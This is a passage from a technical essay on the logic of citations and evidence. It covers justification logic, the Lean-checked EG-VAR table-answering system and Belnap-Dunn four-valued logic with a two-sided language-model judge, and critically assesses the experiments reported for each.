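Justifying the negation ∼⊢α requires a proof that no proof of α exists. If a checker reads source 4 and finds no dates, the assertion about Harrison's age is unjustified because the checker has no proof of it, but the unsuccessful search doesn't justify the negation.

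Carrara and colleagues tried to define denial in this logic and found that no formula expresses it. Denying α requires less than asserting ¬α, since people reasonably deny conspiracy theories that nobody has proved false. But it requires more than lacking a proof of α, since scientists entertain many unproved hypotheses without denying them. For hypotheses, Carrara and colleagues require only a "scintilla of evidence".

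The main gap for citations is that Dalla Pozza and Garola deliberately leave open what counts as proof of an empirical claim, so their logic can't determine whether two web pages prove Harrison's age. Its correctness criterion does exclude source 3, because nothing can prove a false release date. This criterion is therefore far stricter than AIS, under which "he was 63" passes if the system cites sources 1 and 3.

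### From "there is a proof" to "this is the proof"

The box in S4 doesn't identify the proof, and this caused trouble early on. In 1933 Kurt Gödel proposed reading □F as "F is provable". S4 adds these principles to classical logic:

1. □(F → G) → (□F → □G)
2. □F → F
3. □F → □□F
4. If F is a theorem, so is □F.

□F can't mean that F is provable in a particular formal system T, even though all four principles look right for proofs. Applying principle 4 to principle 2 gives □(□F → F). If F is a contradiction, □F → F means that T proves no contradiction, so □(□F → F) means that T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can do that.

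Gödel suggested a way out in a 1938 lecture: write "t is a proof of F" instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), the lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Sergei Artemov had independently developed the idea as the Logic of Proofs. The principle "if t is a proof of F, then F" is harmless for a specific t, because a finite computation can check whether t proves F.

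The new formulas have the form t:F, "t is a reason for F", where t is a justification term. Terms consist of variables, which stand for unspecified reasons, and constants, which stand for reasons that nobody analyses further, typically reasons for axioms. Operations build longer terms out of these. The Logic of Proofs has four principles for them, set out compactly in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014):

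- *Application:* s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G). A reason for a conditional and a reason for its first part combine into a reason for its second part.
- *Sum:* s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F. Adding material to a reason leaves it a reason, just as a set of two encyclopedia volumes still backs whatever one of them backs.
- *Proof checker:* t:F → !t:(t:F). The term !t is a reason to accept that t is a reason for F, like a referee's report on a proof.
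- *Factivity:* t:F → F.

Basic justification logic keeps only application and sum, on top of classical logic.

Artemov's realization theorem connects the terms to S4 in both directions. Replacing every term in a theorem of the Logic of Proofs with a box gives a theorem of S4. Conversely, one can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with suitable terms to get a theorem of the Logic of Proofs. Principle 3, for example, becomes the proof-checker axiom. But if s and t are unrelated reasons, the trivial theorem □F → □F would become s:F → t:F, which is not a theorem. As *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic* (2019) points out, most replacements fail in this way, but the proof of the realization theorem contains an algorithm for finding one that works.

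Every "there is a proof" in S4 can therefore be replaced with a specific proof that one can write down. *What Are Justification Logics?* (Fitting, 2018) has since shown that infinitely many other modal logics have counterparts with justification terms.

### Deriving Harrison's age

Let B be the claim that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, R the claim that *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968, and A the claim that he was 25 when it did. Sources 1 and 2 provide reasons s₁ and s₂. A third reason, k, supports the rule that anyone born on that date was 25 throughout that month.

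| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁:B | source 1 |
| 2 | s₂:R | source 2 |
| 3 | k:(B → (R → A)) | the rule for ages |
| 4 | [k·s₁]:(R → A) | application, steps 3 and 1 |
| 5 | [(k·s₁)·s₂]:A | application, steps 4 and 2 |

The term in the last line works as a citation with its reasoning attached, showing that the claim needs both sources and where each one enters. If an editor withdraws source 2, every claim whose only term contains s₂ loses its support, and a program can list those claims. In an evidence model, combining sources 1 and 2 produces the set of worlds {a}, which doesn't show which pages it came from. The term also makes explicit k, the step that a reader takes without noticing. Here k includes some calendar arithmetic and the assumption that the two pages concern the same man and the same album.

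The sum axiom allows a citation to include irrelevant sources. Since (k·s₁)·s₂ is a reason for A, so is ((k·s₁)·s₂)+s₄, which adds the description of the cover. ALCE lowers the precision of such a citation to 2/3, but justification logic does not penalize it.

The logic also doesn't explain why source 1 is a reason for B. It takes s₁:B as given, so somebody has to read the page first. In the standard models, t:F holds in a world if F is true in every world the agent considers possible and if the modeller counts t as relevant evidence for F. A fan who is certain that Harrison was 25 meets the first condition, but source 4 still isn't a reason for the claim because it isn't relevant evidence for it.

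Justification logic also repairs a weakness of possible-worlds semantics, which treats all necessary truths as the same proposition. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are true in the same worlds, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In justification logic the two can have different terms, and anyone who has a proof that two claims are equivalent can convert a reason for one into a reason for the other. If a claim follows from its source only by a long derivation, its term is long too, so readers can see how much work they would have to do.

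### Sources that can be wrong

Factivity suits mathematical proofs, since whatever has a proof is true, but it doesn't suit web pages. Let s₃ be the reason that source 3 provides for Q, the claim that the album came out in July 2006. With factivity, s₂:R implies R and s₃:Q implies Q. The two dates contradict each other, so every claim follows. Without factivity, [(k·s₁)·s₂] is a reason to believe that Harrison was 25 and a similar term built from s₃ is a reason to believe that he was 63, but neither conclusion follows.

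Dropping factivity only partly contains the conflict. The two dates exclude each other, so the conditional "if R, then if Q, El Paso is the capital of Texas" is trivially true. An agent with a reason c for this conditional also has [(c·s₂)·s₃] as a reason to believe that El Paso is the capital of Texas. The claim itself still can't be derived in the logic, and the conflict is visible in the term, which contains both s₂ and s₃. A checker could reject every term whose sources conflict, which would bring back the consistent families of van Benthem and Pacuit.

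A barn example from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke shows another benefit of tracking reasons. Someone drives through an area full of papier-mâché barns without knowing about them and happens to look at a real one. The driver believes that it is a barn but doesn't know it, since a fake would have looked the same. Now suppose that none of the fakes is red and that the driver sees a red barn. The driver then seems to know that it is a red barn, but apparently still doesn't know the weaker claim this entails, that it is a barn.

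Standard modal logic has only one formula for believing that the object is a barn, and it can't be both knowledge and not knowledge. Justification logic has two formulas, one for each of the driver's reasons. Let u be the reason "it looks like a barn", v the reason "it looks like a red barn", and a the reason for the logical truth that a red barn is a barn. Then u is a reason for "barn" that doesn't amount to knowledge, while a·v, which derives "barn" from "red barn", is a reason that does.

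The same thing happens when a chatbot cites a page by someone who guessed that Harrison was 25 and the two dates are also available. Discrediting the page removes one reason for the claim but leaves (k·s₁)·s₂ intact. A verdict attached to the claim alone, such as "supported" or "unsupported", can't record which reason was removed and which remains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic by Baltag, Renne and Smets (2014) that divides "having a reason" into parts. Its terms are built from certificates, where c_F is the certificate for F. A term is *admissible* for a claim if it has the right form, with each step following by application or sum. It is *good* if everything its certificates certify is true. An agent *possesses* a term after doing the work of collecting and understanding it, so the logic doesn't treat everyone as a perfect reasoner. For example, a reader who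 has never done the subtraction can possess both dates and the rule for ages without possessing their combination.

In these models, all the evidence an agent possesses is good, but she can be wrong about what she possesses. That is how they handle source 3, whose reader believes she has a certificate for 2006 when no such certificate exists. In the earlier Gettier case, sources 1 and 2 were both false but Harrison was 25 anyway. The logic treats this case the same way, because the reader's argument has the right form but she has neither of the certificates she believes she has.

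A program can check admissibility without any information about the world, because only a finite list of formulas fits any given term, but it can't check goodness that way.

### EG-VAR: proofs that start from tool calls

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, applies this division to language models. The system, EG-VAR, answers questions about a table. A model proposes an answer with a proof, and Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts or rejects it. Ren compares the system's evidence objects to justification terms.

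| Layer | What it does | Does the system trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Run fixed queries on the table and record the query, the source and the result | Yes |
| Lifts | Turn facts about cells into claims about the world, by rules written for each table | Yes |
| Lean's kernel | Checks the proof | Yes |
| Solver | A language model that calls the tools, picks the answer and writes the proof | No |

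Suppose the question is which state has the highest incidence of HIV. The formal version, or goal, requires a name, a value, and verified evidence that the named state has the highest rate and that this rate equals the value. The solver calls a tool, which returns the largest number in the "incidence rate" column and finds "alabama" in the "state" column of the same row. These two facts are about cells, but a lift for this table specifies that the "state" column names what each row describes, so they become a claim about Alabama. The solver writes a proof that contains the name "alabama", Lean checks it, and the system publishes the name from the proof as its answer.

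Proofs can also combine several results. One question is how many more executions, in person and in effigy, an Inquisition tribunal in Córdoba recorded than one in Valencia. The solver makes four tool calls, and Lean checks that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34. The proof has the same structure as (k·s₁)·s₂, with recorded tool results in place of the sources.

Verified evidence for a claim comes from a rule called mkVerified, which requires a recorded tool result that establishes the claim. Only the surrounding software can produce these records, so the model can use them but can't make them up.

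Ren calls this the only way to create verified evidence, but the lifts, which are also axioms, turn verified facts about cells into verified claims about the world. The list of permitted axioms even allows a proof without mkVerified, provided it uses a recorded observation and a lift. The protection comes from controlling what can add axioms. The software adds an observation only after a successful tool call, the lifts come from a file fixed in advance, and the model cannot add any axioms. A separate script checks which axioms a finished proof depends on. It also rejects "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which otherwise triggers only a warning.

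Evidence has four grades: verified, supported, plausible and speculative. The rules let the solver lower a grade but not raise one, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If Lean accepts no proof within a set number of steps, the system abstains.

EG-VAR also lacks factivity. In its Lean code, claims about the world have a different type from ordinary mathematical statements, and a claim can never be derived from verified evidence for it. Two tables could therefore provide verified evidence for contradictory claims without making Lean inconsistent.

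### Where the six extra answers came from

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 120 questions about tables from TableBench. It got 107 right from the table alone, 113 with a full set of tools and 114 with only the tools approved for each table. EG-VAR got all 120 right using the same approved tools and Lean.

EG-VAR had another advantage in this test: it received each question already translated into a formal goal, while the other systems received only the English. One question asks which time has the lowest local magnitude, in a table that gives both dates and times of day. Sonnet with tools answered 08:36, but the expected answer was 27 November 1954. EG-VAR couldn't make this mistake because its formal goal named the "date" column. Ren acknowledges that fixing the question's interpretation in advance, not proof-checking alone, closed this gap.

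Another of the six asks for the difference in total goals between the top-scoring forward and the top-scoring midfielder. The expected answer is 7, but Sonnet with tools answered 6. Ren attributes the error to an incomplete sequence of tool calls, but using the wrong column, "league goals" instead of "total goals", also gives 6. In a later test, Sonnet had to write the formal goal itself. It used "league goals", and EG-VAR certified the answer 6.

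Ren describes a question from this first test on which EG-VAR abstained because its table had no suitable lift, while Sonnet with tools answered correctly. That abstention is inconsistent with EG-VAR's perfect score of 120 out of 120, unless it comes from a different run.

### Tables that contradict what the model knows

Ren then changed one or two values in real tables so that they contradicted common knowledge. In one table, the population of Egypt became 12, while Yemen's remained 25,252,000. When asked which country has the larger population, Sonnet looked up both numbers and answered Egypt in all three runs.

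The extreme changes were of this kind. The subtle ones were smaller, such as lowering Mont Blanc's height to 4,500 metres, just below Monte Rosa's. The results table shows how many of 20 answers followed the altered table.

| Change | Set-up | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Table only | 16 | 15 |
| Extreme | Approved tools | 16 | 20 |
| Extreme | EG-VAR | 20 | 20 |
| Subtle | Table only | 10 | 8 |
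| Subtle | Approved tools | 18 | 20 |
| Subtle | EG-VAR | 20 | 20 |

With tools, the weaker model, Haiku, always followed the table, so EG-VAR improved only on Sonnet. Sonnet's errors with tools also fell in a few areas. All four errors with extreme changes concerned the populations of countries. Of the two errors with subtle changes, one concerned Egypt and Yemen and the other the economies of Madrid and Berlin. Ren had set a target in advance for the problem to appear in at least three of five subjects. The extreme changes missed this target, as Ren reports, and Ren designed the subtle changes in response.

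The test measures only whether a model follows its source. Answering "Egypt" is not obviously a mistake, because the answer is true and a table that gives Egypt 12 inhabitants deserves no trust. In a separate trial, the question began "According to the table below", which made "Egypt" a clear error, and Sonnet still gave that answer every time. EG-VAR answered "Yemen" because no proof containing "egypt" would have passed the check. It then labeled as verified the false claim that Yemen has more people than Egypt.

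### Correct proofs of the wrong sentence

The third test is closer to real use, because a language model also had to translate the English question into a formal goal. These are the results for the same 120 questions:

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expected answer | 101 | 105 |
| Differed, but on a defensible reading that the model had logged | 5 | 5 |
| Differed because of a fault in the benchmark | 2 | 2 |
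| Wrong formal goal | 4 | 2 |
| Abstained | 3 | 6 |
| Gave up | 5 | 0 |

The 3.3% error rate that Ren reports for Sonnet is based on only the four wrong goals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The 1.7% for Opus is weaker evidence because Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong goal or given up, and carried over Sonnet's results for the other 111. Opus might have made new mistakes on those, so its error rate on the full set could be higher.

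Lean accepted a proof for each of Sonnet's four wrong goals. One question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. Sonnet's goal left out "top five", so EG-VAR certified 241.6, the average for all the oil and gas companies in the table, instead of 276.06. Another goal counted only hurricanes whose month was exactly "September", so it missed entries such as "September 1979" and gave 9 instead of 19. For a question about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the goal left out the country, even though Sonnet's log recorded a filter for it. The fourth case was the question about goals.

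Lean can't catch such errors, because each proof is a correct proof of its goal. For example, a model might define Harrison's age at the album's release as the year of release minus the year of his birth, which happens to give the right answer, 25. If the album had come out in January 1968, he would have been 24, but the formula would still give 25 and Lean would still accept the proof.

The full system was no more accurate than the tools alone. It matched the expected answer on 101 questions, compared with 114 for Sonnet with approved tools and no proof. This comparison disadvantages EG-VAR, which can decline to answer while the other set-up can't. But only 90% of the 112 answers EG-VAR certified matched, compared with 95% for Sonnet with tools. EG-VAR's figure rises to 96% if answers that reflect defensible readings or faults in the benchmark are counted as correct. The same allowance should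 then apply to 08:36 for Sonnet with tools, which raises its score to 115 of 120, also 96%.

The case for EG-VAR therefore rests on how well an auditor can check an answer. Anyone with the proof, the lifts and about 1,000 lines of Lean code can repeat the check without running a language model, and will get the same result each time. Checking with a judge model requires running a language model, and the result can vary. When the answer is wrong, the auditor can see from the formal goal that "top five" is missing, but only if they can read Lean and look at the goal. A reader who sees only the word "verified" will probably assume that the English sentence was verified.

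The lifts need checking too, since a wrong lift lets Lean certify false claims about every row of a table. The table on country populations alone has 63 lifts. Language models did most of the auditing that Ren describes. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts and formal goals, GPT-5.4 criticized them, and Lean checked their types. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but didn't edit individual entries.

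### From tables to prose

All of Ren's tests use tables, which suit the method unusually well. Once somebody has checked that the "state" column names the subject of each row, that lift can be reused for every row and for many questions. Ren expects the work to shrink as sources become more structured, from plain spreadsheets to databases with typed fields to knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled relations between things.

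Prose is at the other end of this scale. A tool can attest that a page contains the words "born 25 February 1943", but only reading the page shows whom the words describe and whether the author asserts them or quotes someone else. Almost every sentence would need its own lift, and writing one means answering the same question as AIS raters, with the same difficulties over pronouns, hedges and background knowledge.

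The grades offer a partial solution. A language model could read the sentence and supply its interpretation as "plausible" evidence. Lean would then check the calculation of Harrison's age, but the result would stay "plausible" however rigorous the arithmetic. The proof would show which steps depended on the model's reading, so a person could check those and skip the rest. Ren's rules already allow a model to propose evidence at the two lowest grades, but the tests cover only verified answers.

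Ren hopes that documents will eventually carry formal copies of their main claims, which the paper calls sidecars. Harrison's date of birth is easy to publish in that form, and a checker could then skip the prose. But someone still has to check that the formal copy matches the text beside it. A publisher that generates sidecars with a language model could drop a "top five" just as Sonnet did, and every system that relied on the sidecar would repeat the error.

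Harrison's age also needs two sources, but EG-VAR's tests use one table at a time. For sources that disagree, Ren proposes lowering the evidence grade from "verified" to "supported", but hasn't tested this. The release date would drop to "supported" because source 3 contradicts source 2. A date from a single, slightly out-of-date table could receive the same grade even if no source contradicted it, so the reader couldn't tell the two cases apart.

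## Evidence for and against: Belnap and Dunn's four values and a two-sided judge

Instead of lowering the grade of a disputed claim, one can record the evidence for it and against it separately, as the logician Nuel Belnap did in *How a computer should think* (1977). He imagined a computer that answers questions from what several informants have told it, when some of them may contradict each other. For each simple claim, the computer records whether anyone has asserted it and whether anyone has denied it. That gives four values:

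| Value | Asserted? | Denied? | Example from the Harrison sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, told true | Yes | No | Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 |
| F, told false | No | Yes | The album came out in November 1970 |
| B, both | Yes | Yes | The album came out in November 1968 |
| N, neither | No | No | The album sold a million copies |

Source 3 gives July 2006 but doesn't explicitly deny the 1968 date, so somebody has to enter that date as a denial of every other date. In the logic, "released in 1968" and "released in 2006" are just two different simple claims. Without the extra entries, both would get T, and the computer wouldn't detect the conflict.

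### Calculating with four values

Belnap's colleague J. Michael Dunn showed that the values of compound claims follow from the ordinary conditions for truth and falsity, applied separately. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, set them out like this:

- "Not P" is true when P is false, and false when P is true.
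- "P and Q" is true when both are true, and false when at least one is false.
- "P or Q" is true when at least one is true, and false when both are false.

"True" and "false" here mean told true and told false, so a claim can be both. "Not" therefore swaps T and F and leaves B and N as they are. The other two tables are:

| and | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | B | N | F |
| **B** | B | B | F | F |
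| **N** | N | F | N | F |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |

| or | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **B** | T | B | T | B |
| **N** | T | T | N | N |
| **F** | T | B | N | F |

The entries that combine B and N look odd at first. For example, "The album came out in November 1968 and sold a million copies" gets F. Source 3 is evidence against the first half, and therefore against the whole claim. No source supports the second half, so none supports the whole claim.

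The combined claim "Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968" gets B. But "Harrison was 25", entered as a simple claim, gets N because no source mentions his age.

Belnap's informants also speak only about simple claims. If a page states that the album came out in 1968 or 1969 without saying which, each year gets N, and so does "1968 or 1969", even though the page states it. *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, by Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska, lets informants assert compound claims too, using truth tables in which an entry can allow more than one value.

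If the informants are also computers of Belnap's kind, one may report "true only" about a claim and another "both". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, the computer that receives these reports needs 16 values, one for each subset of the original four. A language model that summarizes other models' verdicts is in much the same position.

### Why a contradiction no longer implies everything

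Many-valued logics usually define validity by calling some values "designated", as Panti explains in *Multi-valued Logics*. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do. In Belnap and Dunn's logic the designated values are T and B, so a claim has a designated value if someone has asserted it, whether or not anyone has denied it.

"The album came out in 1968 and it did not come out in 1968" has the value B, which is designated. "El Paso is the capital of Texas" has the value N if no source mentions it. The first claim therefore doesn't imply the second. The classical argument from one to the other has two steps, and only the second fails:

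1. The album came out in 1968, so either it came out in 1968 or El Paso is the capital of Texas.
2. It did not come out in 1968, so El Paso is the capital of Texas.

The second step rules out an option because it is false. That is reasonable only if the option isn't also true, and here informants have both asserted and denied it.

This protection gives up a lot, because people rule out options like this all the time. It also affects conditionals. If "if P then Q" means "not P or Q", as in elementary logic, then P and "if P then Q" no longer guarantee Q. Bílková and colleagues accept this because they use the logic only to describe events, which rarely needs conditionals. Checking Harrison's age does need one, to get from two dates to an age, so a separate rule would have to supply that step.

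The logic also gives up the principle that either a claim or its negation must be true. "The album sold a million copies or it didn't" gets N if "The album sold a million copies" does. No formula built from "not", "and" and "or" is true under every assignment of values.

In return, the logic can handle a single source that contradicts itself. An earlier paper by the same group, *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a database that lists Tom's birthday as both 29 February and 1 March and has nothing on whether he likes apple pie. Van Benthem and Pacuit's evidence models could represent that database only after it was split into pieces, because each piece of evidence must be true in some world.

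### Saying no

The difference between "told false" and "not told true" has a counterpart in the philosophy of language. Frege held that to deny a claim is to assert its negation. Bilateralists hold instead that denial is an act in its own right. *A Paradox of Rejection* compares assertion to answering "yes" to a question and denial to answering "no", and distinguishes both from suspending judgement.

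Ian Rumfitt built a logic on this view in 2000. Its rules let a speaker assert "not P" on the same grounds as denying P, and deny "not P" on the same grounds as asserting P (discussed in *Coordination and Harmony in Bilateral Logic*, del Valle-Inclan and Schlöder, 2023). Rumfitt wanted to show that the rules for using "not" and "and" can give them their classical meanings. Kürbis (*Some Comments on Ian Rumfitt's Bilateralism*, 2016) replies that an intuitionist version also meets Rumfitt's requirements, so separating assertion from denial doesn't by itself settle which logic is right.

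Rumfitt's logic excludes the value B. He insists that asserting and denying the same sentence are contradictory acts, and that the sentence has no definite meaning otherwise. Simonelli, in *There is a Logical Negation*, drops this requirement and combines bilateralism with Belnap and Dunn's values. Asserting a claim is correct if its value includes "true", and denying it is correct if its value includes "false", so both are correct when the value is B.

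Whether a logic should allow evidence both for and against the same claim may depend on the subject. Barroso-Nascimento, Osório and Pimentel (2025), in *Bilateralism with incompatible proofs and refutations*, forbid it because they are modelling mathematics, where a proof of a theorem can't coexist with a refutation. They accept that a logic of people's beliefs should allow it, since people hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. A collection of web pages is more like a person's beliefs than like mathematics.

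### Evidence instead of truth

The logicians Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues read the values as evidence, which can be wrong and can conflict. B then means that there is evidence both that the album came out in 1968 and that it didn't. Few people would accept B if it meant that both were true. Their "logics of evidence and truth" add an operator that marks a claim as settled, and settled claims obey classical logic. If someone finds the record company's paperwork and marks the 1968 date as settled, evidence for and against that date would imply every claim, so whoever maintains the data has to discard the evidence for 2006.

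Evidence also comes in degrees. Bílková and colleagues describe one source that gives a claim a likelihood of 0.4 and another that gives its negation 0.7. These add up to more than 1, which ordinary probability forbids. Their logics allow this in two ways. One assigns each claim two independent numbers, one for the evidence supporting it and one for the evidence against it. The other divides the total probability into four shares: pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty.

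A crude way to get such numbers is to count pages. Suppose that of 100 pages about the album, 40 give only 1968, 30 give only 2006, 20 give both dates and 10 give neither. The evidence for 1968 is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the evidence against it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The total exceeds 1 because more pages give both dates than neither. If 20 pages gave both dates, 20 gave neither and the other 60 gave only one, the two numbers would add up to exactly 1 and look like ordinary probabilities. The conflict would then show only in the four shares or in the separate probability of "1968 and not 1968".

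### Asking a language model twice

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, replace Belnap's informants with a judge model. For each simple claim, their system does the following:

1. It asks the model whether it can verify the claim. The reply must end with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY".
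2. It asks separately whether the model can refute the claim. The reply must end with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE".
3. It asks each question three times and takes the majority answer.
4. It stores the pair of answers as the claim's value and never asks again unless someone clears the entry.

"Verified" with "cannot refute" corresponds to T, and "cannot verify" with "refuted" corresponds to F. Allen and colleagues call a claim a glut if the model both verifies and refutes it, and a gap if the model can do neither. A reply that contains neither phrase counts as a third answer, "undefined", which never occurred in 14,400 evaluations. Their logic, analytic containment, is related to Belnap and Dunn's, and its tables for "not", "and" and "or" are the same as those above when nothing is undefined.

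Allen and colleagues write that their work "empirically validates" Rumfitt's position, but it's hard to see how it could, since that position is about what gives logical words their meaning, and Rumfitt's logic rules out the gluts that make up nearly a third of their results. Simonelli's version of the position fits their system much better.

The pairs also don't always mean the same thing as Belnap's values. The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. Belnap's computer would have recorded B, since there are informants on both sides, but the system records a gap, which is supposed to show that the model lacks relevant knowledge.

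### What the theorems guarantee

Allen and colleagues prove that the proof system for their logic is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the system derives a conclusion from some premises, every assignment of values by a judge that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Completeness is the converse, that if every such assignment makes the conclusion true, the system can derive it from the premises.

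The soundness and completeness proofs are short. A judge's stored answers assign a value to each simple claim, which is all an ordinary interpretation of the logic does, so soundness carries over from the ordinary case. The completeness proof copies the values of any ordinary interpretation into the store, so the system reads every value from there and never calls the language model.

The theorems require only that the judge's answers stay fixed. They would hold even if coin tosses had filled the store. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the results concern how the system handles the values, not whether the values are good. Lean's guarantee in EG-VAR is similarly limited, since a flawless proof could start from the wrong formal goal.

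The theorems also don't make the judge's answers consistent with one another. A model might verify that Harrison was born in 1943 and, when asked separately, verify that he was born in 1940. Neither claim would be a glut, and the two would not conflict in the logic unless someone added a rule that a person has only one birth year.

### Where the six points come from

To test the values, Allen and colleagues built two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them right and half wrong. One set came from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on general topics. In May 2025, they tested three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones from the same companies, all of which are now well behind the leading models. As a baseline, the same models judged each answer simply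 true or false.

| Questions | Models | Two-sided macro-F1 | Answered by two-sided judge (%) | One-sided macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 69.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| GPQA | Smaller | 60.8 | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 73.6 | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 62.4 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The two-sided judge scores about 6 points higher on average, but its score covers only the items it answered with a plain T or F. About 30% of all items were gluts and 11% to 20% were gaps. The one-sided judge had to answer nearly all items, including the hard ones.

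For the larger models on GPQA, macro-F1 should be close to plain accuracy, because half of the answers were right and half wrong. Out of 100 items, the two-sided judge then gets about 41 right and 18 wrong and leaves 41 unanswered, while the one-sided judge gets about 63 right and 37 wrong. If the two agreed on the 59 items that both answered, the one-sided judge got 22 of the 41 skipped items right, which is little better than guessing. So the two-sided judge seems to skip harder items, but any sensible rule for skipping would do that and would raise the score.

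Two comparisons would show whether the second question adds anything more. The easier one, which needs no new data, would score the one-sided verdicts on only the items that the two-sided judge answered. If they do equally well there, the second question helped only to choose the items. The other would let the one-sided judge abstain too, until it answered the same share of items. For example, it could repeat its question and drop the items on which its answers varied most. Allen and colleagues report neither comparison. They argue that abstaining on gluts and gaps is more principled because language models' own confidence scores are poorly calibrated. That may be true, but it is a reason to run the comparison. A fair baseline could also use more text and time, since the two-sided judge used about twice as much text and took nearly three times as long.

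The results for different prompts suggest that the gain is fragile. A "direct" prompt simply asks for the verdict. A "step-by-step" prompt has the model look for evidence first, and the third kind adds worked examples. This table averages the published results over the six models and both sets of questions:

| Prompt | Gluts (%) | Gaps (%) | Answered (%) | Two-sided macro-F1 | One-sided macro-F1 |
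|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 21 | 69 | 65.8 | 61.7 |
| Step-by-step | 46 | 7 | 47 | 66.3 | 58.6 |
| With examples | 36 | 7 | 57 | 65.5 | 59.4 |

(The individual results imply somewhat higher coverage on GPQA than the summary above, 65% for the larger models instead of 59%.)

With the step-by-step prompt, the two-sided judge leaves 22 more items per hundred unanswered than with the direct prompt, but its score barely changes. If gluts marked the cases that a model finds hard, skipping so many more of them should have raised the score. Its lead over the one-sided judge grows from 4 points to almost 8, mainly because the one-sided judge gets worse.

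With the direct prompt, models lack an answer more often than they contradict themselves, contrary to what Allen and colleagues conclude. Rewording the instructions can evidently remove most gluts, although Allen and colleagues describe them as contradictions in the model's own knowledge, which no rewording of the claim can resolve. Llama 4 Maverick's glut rate on GPQA was 37% with the step-by-step prompt and 4% with the direct one. The step-by-step prompts tell the model not to look for faults when verifying, and to build a case against the answer when refuting. A model that follows both instructions will produce a glut even if its knowledge is consistent.

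The results also depend on the model. With step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA, the GPT models produced gluts for 59% of items and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts for 20% and gaps for 30%. For GPT-4o Mini on GPQA, the two-sided method lowered the score with all three prompts, from 53.8 to 42.8 in the worst case. The model had refuted nearly every answer on which it gave a plain verdict, including many correct ones.

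The scoring also counts both gluts and gaps as items without an answer. The tests therefore can't show whether it is useful to tell them apart, which was the reason for having four values.

### Planted errors about medicines

Allen and colleagues also demonstrate the full system on a set of statements about medicines. They entered 28 rules, some deliberately wrong, and 200 facts. One wrong rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the system inferred that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o, the judge, could not verify this conclusion but could refute it, so the system recorded a conflict.

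The system inferred 712 new statements and found 92 conflicts. In 25 of the conflicts it had inferred that an opioid is not addictive, and in 11 that a beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma. In classical logic, any one of the conflicts would have implied every statement about every drug. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

These 92 conflicts are disagreements between two informants, as in Belnap's original problem, whereas the gluts in the question-answering tests came from the judge contradicting itself. In each conflict, a rule supports a statement and the judge gives a plain "false". A one-sided judge that answered "false" would have exposed the same conflicts. The second question made a visible difference for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which the judge could neither verify nor refute. Allen and colleagues explain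 that low doses protect the heart in some people but carry a risk of bleeding. This gap, like the one about 1492, comes from evidence on both sides.

The example shows that a language model can catch mistakes that ordinary consistency checks miss because they are logically consistent. It doesn't show how reliably the model does this, because Allen and colleagues count the conflicts but not the planted errors that the judge missed or the correct statements that it disputed.

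A contradiction can also do harm even when the logic tolerates it. A statement with the value B is still at least true, so rules still apply to it. If the data included a rule that pharmacists may sell non-addictive sedatives without a prescription, the system would infer that they may sell Valium that way. Allen and colleagues point out that a program can identify which conclusions rest on disputed premises and treat them with caution. Someone has to build that step, and justification terms, which record the premises behind each conclusion, would be a natural way to do it.

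### Giving the judge a source

Throughout, the judge answers from memory. A verdict of "verified" means that the model rated the claim as correct, and doesn't show whether a cited page supports it. Allen and colleagues suggest giving the judge retrieved documents in future work. The theorems would still hold, since they require only that the stored answers stay fixed.

The two questions would then become whether the text supports the claim and whether it contradicts the claim. For the claim that *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968, a judge that makes no mistakes would answer as follows:

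| Text supplied | Supports? | Contradicts? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 2 (November 1968) | Yes | No | T |
| Source 3 (July 2006) | No | Yes | F |
| Sources 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | B |
| Source 4 (album cover) | No | No | N |

A reader could now check a glut by finding the two dates. The scoring would also have to change, because a judge that reads source 3 correctly will accept the claim that the album came out in 2006, and a test that compares verdicts with the truth would mark that verdict wrong.

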